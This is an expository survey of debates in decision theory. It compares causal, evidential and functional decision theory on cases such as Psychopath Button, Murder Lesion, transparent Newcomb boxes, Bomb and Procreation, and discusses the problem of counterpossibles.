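EDT values pressing at 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80, so it recommends not pressing. CDT uses Paul's present credence q that he is a psychopath, because pressing wouldn't turn him into one. Pressing is then worth 10 − 100q, or about 7.2, so it looks better than refraining.

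Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an act you confidently expect to turn out worse than the alternative. If an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs. He traces CDT's mistake to the feature that had won him over to the theory, which is that it holds the agent's beliefs about causes fixed while she compares her acts. This gives the right answer in the smoking lesion case but, in his view, the wrong one in the button case. He had no other theory to offer, though he wished he did.

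### What deliberation does to Paul

The value of 7.2 depends on Paul thinking he is unlikely to press. As he leans towards pressing, he grows more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. On the deliberational version of CDT that Joyce applied to Death in Damascus, his deliberation stops when q reaches 10%, where both acts are worth 0. He is then also about 10% confident that he will press. If death were worth −390 to him, his deliberation would stop when q reached 2.5%, and he would be less than 2% confident that he would press.

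Levinstein and Soares think this gets the case "close to right". Schwarz also denies that CDT tells Paul to decide to press. He says Paul should become undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Risk aversion would make pressing less likely still, and Solomon suggests it might make the case less embarrassing for causal theorists. If Paul weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, q at his resting point falls from 10% to about 5%.

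But Joyce's view still permits Paul to press, even though his credence that he will press is low. Once he has reached the resting point, he may choose either act, and 90% of those who press die. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that pressing is plainly irrational.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's examples add nothing to any existing case against CDT, and that they don't refute the theory if Newcomb's problem doesn't. Ahmed is a critic of CDT, so this is not special pleading. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends the theory against Psychopath Button.

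### What being a psychopath consists in

An FDT agent has to know whether being a psychopath depends on what her algorithm returns. In the terms of *Functional Decision Theory*, she is asking whether the trait is more like a predictor or more like a lesion. Levinstein and Soares admit that there are several ways to model this, and choose one on which psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Her algorithm determines how she would act, so it also determines whether she is a psychopath. The two graphs look like this:

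```
CDT:  psychopath  →  act  →  payoff
      psychopath  →  payoff

FDT:  FDT(P, G)  →  act  →  payoff
      FDT(P, G)  →  psychopath  →  payoff
```

If the agent's algorithm returned "press", she would be a psychopath and the button would kill her, so she refrains. Levinstein and Soares grant that people are either born psychopaths or not, and that pressing the button can't causally change this. But they hold that the trait still depends on her decision, as the prediction in Newcomb's problem does.

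This gives the answer most people want, for a reason most people would recognise. But it depends on more than the idea that psychopathy is a matter of dispositions. A disposition covers many situations, and someone who behaves decently in all the others might not become a psychopath by returning "press" in this one. Levinstein and Soares have to assume either that this one answer is enough to make someone a psychopath or that an algorithm that returned it would also return alarming answers elsewhere. Working out what else would be different requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which FDT lacks.

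A causal theorist might adopt the same reading. If being a psychopath partly consists in being willing to press this button, then it may be true that Paul would be a psychopath if he pressed it, just as someone who told a lie would be a liar. CDT could then recommend refraining without any deliberation. But the theorist would have to count facts settled at birth as depending on a present act, which most causal theorists won't do.

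Suppose instead that psychopathy is a brain condition that sometimes makes people press the button regardless of what they have concluded. Levinstein and Soares mention this way of modelling the case in a note, but they don't work out the answer. The trait no longer depends on the algorithm's output, so if an FDT agent has Paul's beliefs, her credence that she is a psychopath stays just under 3% whichever output she considers. Whenever her algorithm controls what she does, "press" is worth 7.2 more than "refrain". FDT therefore firmly recommends pressing, the answer that Egan thought refuted CDT, whereas Joyce's agent would be torn.

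An agent unsure which reading is correct can weight them by her credences, as FDT's general formula requires. Suppose she gives probability w to the reading on which psychopathy consists in how her algorithm decides. Pressing loses her 80 if that reading is correct and gains her at most 7.2 if it isn't, so she refrains if w is above about 8%. A cautious FDT agent would therefore usually not press the button. But a modeller still has to specify the possible graphs, and Soares and Fallenstein had criticised CDT for relying on a modeller's judgement in the same way.

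### Murder Lesion with its figures

Egan's other case, Murder Lesion, has an outside cause built into it. Levinstein and Soares use the figures that Joyce (2012) gave it in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. You have a gun aimed at Alfred, a despot, and care only about your fellow citizens. If you kill him, life in your country will improve, but if you shoot and miss, he will make it much worse. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

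| | You have the lesion | You don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

In a population of 1,000, 160 people shoot and miss and 80 shoot and hit. Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, and recommends not shooting. CDT starts from the 20% credence that you have the lesion and values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it seems to recommend shooting.

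Joyce replies, as he does about Death in Damascus, that you shouldn't act on that figure before you have finished deliberating. Doing so would be like betting at blackjack without looking at your second card when you could look for free. The better shooting looks to you, the more likely you are to shoot, and so the more likely you are to have the lesion. Shooting is worth 10 − 40q, where q is your credence that you have the lesion, so you stop deliberating when q is 0.25. Both acts are then worth 0, and Joyce says you may do either.

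He doesn't trust the intuition that shooting is wrong, because people tend to be too cautious when they could keep things as they are. He offers a version in which doing nothing is less comfortable. Alfred is about to murder ten innocent people, an outcome worth −10. Killing him first brings the payoff back to 0, while shooting and missing makes it −40. The differences between the payoffs are the same as before, but some people no longer want to hold fire. This is a fair reason to be wary of intuitions about Murder Lesion, where Egan also found opinion divided. It is a weaker reason to doubt the intuition about the button, which is nearly universal.

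Armendt, who defended CDT's changing advice in Death in Damascus, also denies that Murder Lesion is a counterexample.

### How often a causal decision theorist shoots

The 2017 draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that CDT agents will shoot with 25% probability "no matter how strong the correlation" between shooting and shaky hands. This is wrong because, at the resting point, 25% is the agent's credence that she has the lesion, and her credence that she will shoot is usually different. The accepted manuscript of the journal version repeats the claim.

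Let p be her credence that she will shoot. Suppose her choice remains as strong evidence about the lesion as it was at the start, so that she is 66.7% confident that she has the lesion if she shoots and 5.3% confident if she doesn't. Then 0.667p + 0.053(1 − p) = 0.25, and p is about 32%. If the correlation is nearly perfect, p is about 25%. The average payoffs below assume that she shoots as often as she expects to.

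| Credence in the lesion if she shoots | Credence in the lesion if she doesn't | Chance that she shoots | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 25% | −7.5 |
| 66.7% | 5.3% | 32% | −5.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 37.5% | −3.75 |

One could instead assume fixed shooting rates of 80% for people with the lesion and 10% for people without it. The probability of shooting is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%. Joyce gives no shooting rate himself, and he doubts that fixing these rates suits an agent who thinks she is free, because the lesion would set her odds of shooting whatever she concluded.

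The error doesn't remove the objection that agents who never shoot get 0 while CDT agents lose on average. Joyce had already considered a version in which the agent is more than 99.9% confident that she has the lesion if she shoots, and he still permits shooting. He says that shooters nearly always miss, but people who hold fire nearly always pass up a shot that would have hit. At the resting point, a 25% chance of losing 30 balances a 75% chance of forgoing 10. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because such a strong correlation makes the lesion seem to leave the agent no choice.

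### Where the lesion enters the graph

CDT's graph for Murder Lesion has an arrow from the lesion to the act. If we replaced the act with the variable for the algorithm's output and kept the arrow, FDT would give the same answer as CDT. Levinstein and Soares see that this would be awkward, since they blame CDT's mistakes on its ignoring subjunctive dependence. They reply that there can be no arrow from the lesion to the algorithm's output. FDT(P, G) is a fixed function, and a lesion can't change what it returns for given inputs, any more than it could change the sum of two numbers.

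The lesion is nevertheless supposed to affect whether people shoot. So for an FDT agent, something besides the output of FDT(P, G) must help to determine the act. Egan doesn't say what, which is why Levinstein and Soares call the case underspecified. The lesion might change the agent's beliefs or desires, which are inputs to the function. An agent who knew her own inputs might then be able to tell whether she had the lesion, as in the tickle defence.

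Levinstein and Soares work through a different possibility, in which the lesion sometimes overrides the algorithm. Everyone is born with either a disposition to shoot or a disposition to hold fire. With probability y, a person acts on her disposition whatever FDT recommends. Otherwise she does what FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the disposition to shoot with probability x, and people without it have the disposition to hold fire with probability x.

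FDT's output makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − y of cases. Having the lesion doesn't affect how likely a person is to be in that group, so 20% of the group have it. Returning "shoot" therefore adds (1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y to the average payoff. This is above zero unless y is 1, so FDT recommends shooting.

The published figures fit this model if FDT recommends holding fire, x is 8/9 and y is 0.9. The 1,000 people then divide up as follows:

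| | With the lesion | Without it | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 160 | 80 | −4,000 |
| Hold fire automatically | 20 | 640 | 0 |
| Do what FDT recommends | 20 | 80 | 0 if they hold fire, 200 if they shoot |

If FDT recommends shooting instead, the average payoff rises from −4 to −3.8, and the shooting rates rise from 80% to 90% among people with the lesion and from 10% to 20% among those without it. No values of x and y give the original rates if FDT recommends shooting and everyone outside the automatic groups follows it. So the model doesn't quite match the case as Joyce described it, unless so few people follow FDT that their choices hardly affect the figures.

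### Factors outside the theory's control

Even after the change, people who shoot average about −11, and people who don't shoot get 0. Levinstein and Soares fault CDT because its followers do predictably worse than people who never shoot, but they excuse FDT because the shooters' losses come from "factors outside of FDT's control". This is true in their model, because the automatic shooters would have fired whatever FDT recommended, and those who follow its recommendation gain 2 each on average by shooting.

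However, a causal theorist who accepts the model will shoot too. Joyce says CDT recommends shooting, and is right to, if learning how good shooting looks gives you no evidence about whether you have the lesion. That condition holds in the model, because people with and without the lesion get the same answer when they calculate. Levinstein and Soares therefore test CDT and FDT on different versions of the case, and the correlation between the lesion and shooting survives deliberation only in the version they use for CDT.

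Causal theorists could offer a similar excuse in the version of the case used against CDT. Deliberation ends in a tie, so if shooters still tend to have the lesion, something connected with the lesion must be breaking the tie. CDT doesn't control that either. It does permit agents to leave the choice to such a process, which can lead to bad results. The average payoff would be 2 if all 1,000 people shot, with 800 hitting and 200 missing, and 0 if nobody shot, but it is −4 at the original shooting rates. But this comparison favours always shooting, so it doesn't support the complaint that CDT agents ought to behave like people who never shoot.

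Two-boxers since Lewis have made the same excuse for their own losses. FDT's proponents can reply that the excuse works for FDT's shooters but not for two-boxers, because the lesion rate stays at 20% whatever FDT recommends, while the contents of box B depend on the recommendation. If everyone who follows FDT switched from holding fire to shooting, they would gain on average, but if they all switched from one-boxing to two-boxing, they would lose an average of $979,000 each.

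A two-boxer will accept the arithmetic but reject the test, because she counts anything her act doesn't cause as "outside my control", and that includes both the lesion and the contents of the box. The excuse separates the two cases only for someone who already thinks a past prediction can depend on a present decision. It therefore keeps FDT consistent but gives a two-boxer no new reason to change her mind.

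## Cases brought against functional decision theory: Bomb, transparent boxes and Procreation

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and an agent sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT does too, since the agent can already see the million and the agent's choice is no further evidence about it. FDT recommends taking only box B and leaving the visible $1,000.

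Gary Drescher published the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem in 2006, and *Functional Decision Theory* calculates the average payoffs for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The FDT agent considers what would happen if her algorithm responded to a full box with "one box" or with "two boxes". If it responded with "one box", she would find the million 99% of the time. Otherwise she would find box B empty and take both boxes for $1,000, since the predictor's rule doesn't cover what she does when box B is empty. That averages $990,010. If her algorithm responded with "two boxes", she would see a full box only when the predictor made a mistake, and she would average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She doesn't doubt that the million in front of her is there, but when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which box B would probably have been empty.

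Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she expects the agent to pay her $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe, she gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT advise against it. The driver can tell that an agent who follows either theory won't pay, so she leaves her to die. The payoffs match those of the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million. Yet many people think that the agent in the desert should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from vivid details, or from the feeling that one shouldn't cheat someone who has saved one's life. The second explanation also helps their opponents, who can say that gratitude is a reason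 to pay the driver and that nobody owes the predictor anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments concern what agents would do in advance. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they had the chance before the prediction. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, and Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice recommends paying to avoid information.

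Schwarz calls FDT's advice here "insane". Whatever the agent sees in box B, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A reader commented on his post that the large prize and a dislike of greed make one-boxing look better than it is, and proposed a case with smaller stakes, which Schwarz tidied up. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying him she worked out what FDT would advise him to do on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if it had advised keeping the money. Fred ends up with $11 if FDT advises returning the $9 and $10 if it advises keeping it, so FDT advises him to hand over $9 that is already in his wallet.

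Fred should be hard to convince. If Alice's story is true, a policy of returning the money gains him $1, and if she invented it, the policy costs him $9. FDT therefore recommends returning the money if he is more than 90% sure of the story and keeping it if he is less sure.

### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

The FDT agent gives up $1,000 in the transparent boxes case and still leaves rich, but in MacAskill's Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, she gives up her life. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if the simulation took Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion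 trillion (10²⁴) cases, and wrote the agent a note saying that the prediction was Right and so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb and no fee.

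MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation in Bomb violates a principle any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. She doesn't need expected utility theory to work this out. In Bomb, she knows that taking one box means burning and taking the other means losing $100, and FDT recommends burning.

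The principle also applies to the two full boxes and to the rescued hitchhiker, so anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker has a purely self-interested reason to pay has already rejected it. Bomb raises the stakes, because an agent who violates the principle there loses their life rather than some money.

One could object that nobody should be completely certain what a box contains. MacAskill answers that, on some views, people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a version of the principle that required only near-certainty would work just as well. The blogger Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023), accepts the principle but would apply it when the predictor runs her simulation. At that point, someone who takes Left is practically guaranteed to live and pay nothing.

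### The sum from before the prediction

Heighn had worked out this defence a year earlier in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022). Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left has a one in 10²⁴ chance of killing the agent, and a policy of taking Right costs her $100. If death is as bad as losing $1 million, the expected loss from taking Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

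*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) compares blaming the bomb-taker to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed, when they should be judged by what they knew as they boarded. The analogy comes from a reader of MacAskill's essay. Demski, commenting on the same essay, compares the complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds and calls it irrational after losing.

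Both analogies leave out that the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb before she chooses and can still pay $100 and live. The passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, and the gambler can't take back his stake. The agent is more like someone who has a ticket, learns that the plane is going to crash, and boards anyway because buying the ticket was sensible.

The tiny error rate may also distract from the disagreement. Suppose that the predictor is wrong once in a million cases, that death is as bad as losing $10 million, and that a billion people of each kind face the boxes. Those who take Right pay $100 billion in fees. Among those who take Left, 1,000 burn to death, a loss equivalent to $10 billion, so the policy of taking Left still costs only a tenth as much. But it requires a thousand people to pick up a bomb they can see, and none of them saves anybody $100, because the others'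 boxes are already empty.

Demski defends judging by the average with a rule about how to pose decision problems. He says that anyone describing a situation should have in mind a definite procedure that puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do under the whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure starts with the simulation, and people who take Left nearly always get through it unharmed. Demski likewise takes the claim that UDT earns the most to mean that its policies have the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial credences.

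MacAskill objects that this standard ignores what people learn. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By your original credences you should still order avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that the standard compares whole policies, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado whatever happens". Demski is right, so an updateless agent doesn't ignore evidence in ordinary life. Choosing a policy in advance gives a different answer from updating first only when something in the situation depends on what the agent would have done if she had seen something else. In Bomb, the predictor's action depends on this, and MacAskill can still ask why an agent who sees the bomb should care how well her policy would have done if there had been no bomb.

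### Whether the agent could be the simulation

One answer is that she can't be sure she is the one who would burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues for this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which you don't know how the coin landed. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if it landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so you should take the box. Asking what you should do if the coin landed tails doesn't help, because you can't tell whether it did. Similarly, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, so neither can act on the assumption that she is the real one.

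The argument gives less support to taking Left than it seems to, because under CDT, doubt about whether she is the simulation supports whichever choice the agent already expects to make. Suppose that, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, the simulation is conscious and cares about the real agent's interests, and that it always sees a bomb. If the agent expects to take Right, the real agent also sees a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either one. Taking Left then means a 50% chance of burning to death for a 50% chance of saving $100, and CDT recommends Right. If she expects to take Left, the real agent sees a bomb only when the predictor errs, so she is almost certainly the simulation and CDT recommends Left. An EDT agent with the same doubt would take Left, because choosing Left would be nearly conclusive evidence that she was the simulation.

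Critics also reject the argument's assumptions. A commenter on the 2025 essay noted that the argument fails if the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating her, though FDT still seems to recommend Left in that case. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone conscious knows she is real. It adds that a self-interested simulated agent wouldn't care what happened to somebody outside the simulation.

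A discussion under MacAskill's essay took up that last point. Someone who cares only about herself, whether she is real or simulated, will reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is in a simulation, which is about to end, and that Left will kill her if she is real, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent her preferences, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without identifying which person in them is her. The commenter who raised this thought it harmless for designers of AI systems, who can choose not to build in that kind of selfishness, but a real difficulty for a theory meant to advise people, who may well have it.

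### Whether the situation could arise

Some of the dispute over Bomb arises because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken that box, so a visible bomb means that the predictor has made her one mistake, and FDT then agrees that the agent should take Right. FDT gives the advice he describes, to take Left, only if the simulation saw a bomb.

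The note also causes a problem, because someone who always does the opposite of the prediction in the note will make the predictor wrong every time. So no predictor can leave everyone a truthful note and also be right about nearly everyone. One can repair the case by having the predictor predict only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, much as Drescher's predictor predicts only the response to a full box. FDT still recommends taking Left in the repaired case, so the objection still applies.

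In practice an FDT agent would probably take Right. Suppose she thinks the predictor might have put a bomb in Left whatever the prediction was. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, taking Left stops being the better policy once the probability of this exceeds about one in 100,000. It would be hard to be more confident than that about a dead stranger's methods. MacAskill can stipulate that there is no such doubt, as philosophers often do, but people who find it obvious that they would take Right may be responding to a doubt they are supposed to ignore.

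In comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a supporter of UDT argued that the two sides disagree because they interpret the problem differently. Most readers assume that the scene described is real. A supporter of UDT treats it as an input to the agent's algorithm, and whether anyone ever receives that input depends on the agent's policy. A critic found this unintelligible, since anything happening to him is real by definition. The supporter replied that one can always ask what an agent would do in a situation that never occurs, and that predictors do just that. This explains how the predictor can ask the question, but not why someone holding the note should answer as if she might be only an example in the predictor's reasoning.

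### Procreation

In Bomb, FDT agents do better on average, and the argument is about whether the average matters. Schwarz wanted a case in which they simply have worse lives. In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is certain would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none. An FDT agent therefore has a child and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has no child and is happy.

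In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn assigns values to the outcomes in Procreation. A life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them $100,000 and never existing nothing. The father's decision matches the output of the son's algorithm 99% of the time. If the algorithm returns "procreate", the son's expected payoff is 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000. If it returns "don't", the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. With these values, FDT recommends having a child only if the father's decision would match the son's more than 91% of the time.

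Heighn accepts that the FDT son has the worse life but thinks the comparison unfair. The father shares the FDT son's theory and not the CDT son's, so the two sons face different problems. In Heighn's revised version, the father follows whichever theory the son follows. FDT sons then exist and are miserable, while CDT sons mostly don't exist, because their fathers decided as they would have. The four possibilities look like this:

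| | The son follows CDT | The son follows FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The father follows FDT | Alive and happy | Alive and miserable |
| The father follows CDT | Probably never born | Probably never born |

Schwarz compares the two cells in the top row, and Heighn compares the bottom left cell with the top right one. Heighn also claims that a mirror image of Schwarz's case, with a father who follows CDT, would favour FDT sons, who would live happily while CDT sons would not exist. This is a mistake, because a father who follows CDT probably has no son of either kind, and any son he has by accident will be happy under either theory.

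Yudkowsky and Soares had noted a similar difficulty in a footnote. If a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game built around the CDT agent's own copy, but they know of no general method for converting one such game into the other. Heighn's revision makes this conversion for Procreation.

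Whether the revision is fairer depends on whose decision theory is being chosen. An engineer who designs only the son, with an FDT father already in place, should give him CDT, while one who sets the theory for the whole family should choose FDT. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's own dispositions when measuring success, but he objects that FDT also counts the father's decision, which is not an effect of anything in the son. Heighn's revision doesn't answer this objection, because it gives the son credit for his father's theory.

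A commenter on Heighn's essay made a simpler objection, that the son already exists. FDT does better in the revised case only if he cares how often people like him come into existence, and he may not.

Other readers of Schwarz's post doubted that the case is coherent. A father following FDT would have had a child only if his own existence had depended on his father in the same way, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable by having a child, and the line should have ended with him. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This removes the contradiction, but a son who thought about his ancestors would find this harder to believe, and with Heighn's figures he must be quite confident of it before FDT recommends having a child.

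### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the utility that agents achieve as the main reason to accept FDT. They ask readers to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a daughter in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse. In the blackmail cases, Schwarz distinguishes between comparing agents in the same situation and comparing them over a lifetime, and only the second comparison favours FDT.

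MacAskill instead divides the question by what is being evaluated, which can be acts, the dispositions that lead to them, or the procedures by which people decide. The best option at one level may not lead to the best at another. Yudkowsky and Soares write at different points about how FDT agents fare, how they do on average if they face a problem repeatedly, and how much theories "tend to achieve in practice". MacAskill thinks they usually mean that FDT is the procedure that would get an agent the most utility over her life. If so, FDT judges acts by whether they conform to the best procedure, while CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so the three theories are not rivals.

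He doubts that FDT would win even on those terms, because which procedure earns the most depends on what the world contains. If he knew that a long-dead predictor had filled his daughter's opaque box, and she didn't know, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. He adds that nobody could run any of these theories from moment to moment, so the most profitable procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules.

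*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the first part of this. It says that the whole point of FDT is to produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime, and that it doesn't matter if the other theories had a different aim. It answers the point about rough rules by saying that people can approximate FDT. But "over a lifetime" doesn't describe the comparison that supports taking Left in Bomb. The agent has one life, and taking Left ends it. The average that favours Left covers the lives she might have had if the predictor had forecast something else.

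Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem itself. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz asks what sort of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, EDT will often do best. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't affect. He can see another reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

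The 2026 essay tries to show that FDT loses elsewhere by describing a predictor who gives $1 million to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded an almost identical example because it rewards people for their behaviour in a different problem. The essay has a better case, in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard this is fair, since the predictor cares only about what you will do. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if waking is worth enough to you. The case has the same structure as that of the hitchhiker who pays the driver, except that there is no driver to be grateful to and you have thirty years to forget the bargain. Many people who would pay the driver will hesitate to cut off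 the leg, which suggests that gratitude is part of why they would pay.

MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess everything separately, including acts and dispositions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act while being a cooperator is the right disposition, if other people can tell what sort of person you are. He says the same about blackmail and the hitchhiker. Demski replies that separating acts from dispositions describes the oddity of CDT without removing it. If agents could choose a decision procedure for future problems, those using CDT or EDT would often choose FDT, whereas those using FDT would keep it. A causal theorist will reply, as to the argument from wealth, that predictors sometimes reward irrational choices.

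The debate between Heighn and a blogger called omnizoid came down to whether decision theories are about what kind of agent to be. Omnizoid wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that they are not, although nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average. Heighn answered in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that they are.

### A theory of commitment

If the two sides are asking different questions, it is less surprising that FDT has not caught on in universities, as both MacAskill and Schwarz report. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that they revise and resubmit it, but the editors rejected it. He stresses that he didn't mark it down for failing to convince him, since published papers rarely do. He complained, among other things, that the presentation was unclear and that the paper didn't discuss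 closely related work, such as David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory.

In 2026 a writer sympathetic to FDT proposed a truce in which its defenders would stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice and treat it as a theory of commitment. Almost everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. The proposal generalises this by having the agent resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. From then on she behaves as FDT recommends. She leaves the visible $1,000, pays the driver and, if she ever finds the bomb, takes the box containing it. Decision theory would still study which acts are rational, while the new subject would study which irrational acts an agent should bind herself to perform.

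This proposal fits much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, since they describe FDT agents as acting as they would ideally have committed to act. But they also argue that if making a commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. The proposal keeps their advice but drops this inference, which is the part philosophers reject.

It is harder to say what happens when the agent meets the bomb. If her resolution really binds her, she has no choice left for a decision theory to evaluate. If she could still take the other box, she needs a reason not to, and the proposed reason is something like loyalty to her past self. She might value that loyalty more than her life, but then CDT would also recommend taking the box with the bomb, just as it recommends that Schwarz's proud agent refuse blackmail.

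Making the resolution today also can't change a forecast that somebody made yesterday, as Retro Blackmail showed. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true of people, but less so of a program if others have old copies of it. It isn't true of the agent in Bomb, whose predictor is long dead. Her resolution did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box unless she made it before the predictor ran the simulation.

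## Can the theory be made precise? Agents that reason by proof about their own code

FDT and UDT both require an agent to suppose that its algorithm returns outputs that it logically cannot return. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. People handle some of these without trouble. Soares and Fallenstein give an example using P = NP, the hypothesis in computer science that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The claim "if P were equal to NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail" would still seem sensible even if somebody had proved that P is not equal to NP. But in formal logic any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so logic gives no reason to prefer this claim to the opposite one, that the encryption would not fail.

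Soares and Fallenstein knew of no theory of counterpossibles that an agent could use to make decisions. They examined two attempts at such a theory. The first adds logical facts to a causal graph, and the second searches for proofs about the agent's code.

### Drawing the graph

The graph-based version of UDT works like FDT's formula, except that the agent sets the output of its algorithm to a whole policy instead of a single act. Applying it is straightforward once somebody has drawn the graph, but nobody knows how to derive the graph from a detailed description of the world.

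CDT already has part of this trouble with the node for the agent's act. UDT also has to separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it, and to recognise the same algorithm elsewhere. For example, the graph needs an arrow to any opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who runs the agent's algorithm, even if that opponent's version is in another programming language or has been scrambled to make it hard to read.

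Finding every exact copy would not be enough. Suppose the opponent does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating averages 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. A search for copies would miss this opponent, though a person who knows the opponent's rule can easily draw the right graph, with one arrow to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance. This case is still easy because the opponent's rule refers to the agent. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, for example because they rely on a rough model of how such agents behave. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control drops off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they don't know how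 that would work.

### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm for the graph to represent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that omits the minus sign where we would expect it and shows it where we wouldn't. If the sign means the same thing on both, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then negates it, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers on the foreign calculator, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is correct. If he is right, it is also arbitrary whether a predictor who simulates the agent has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how we choose to interpret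 the predictor's symbols.

The calculator example doesn't quite establish this. Whatever the minus sign means, the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum that the ordinary one computes. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337. Two results can depend on the same computation even if the machines then process its output differently. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know whether the box would have been full, and relabelling the predictor's symbols doesn't change what the predictor puts in the box.

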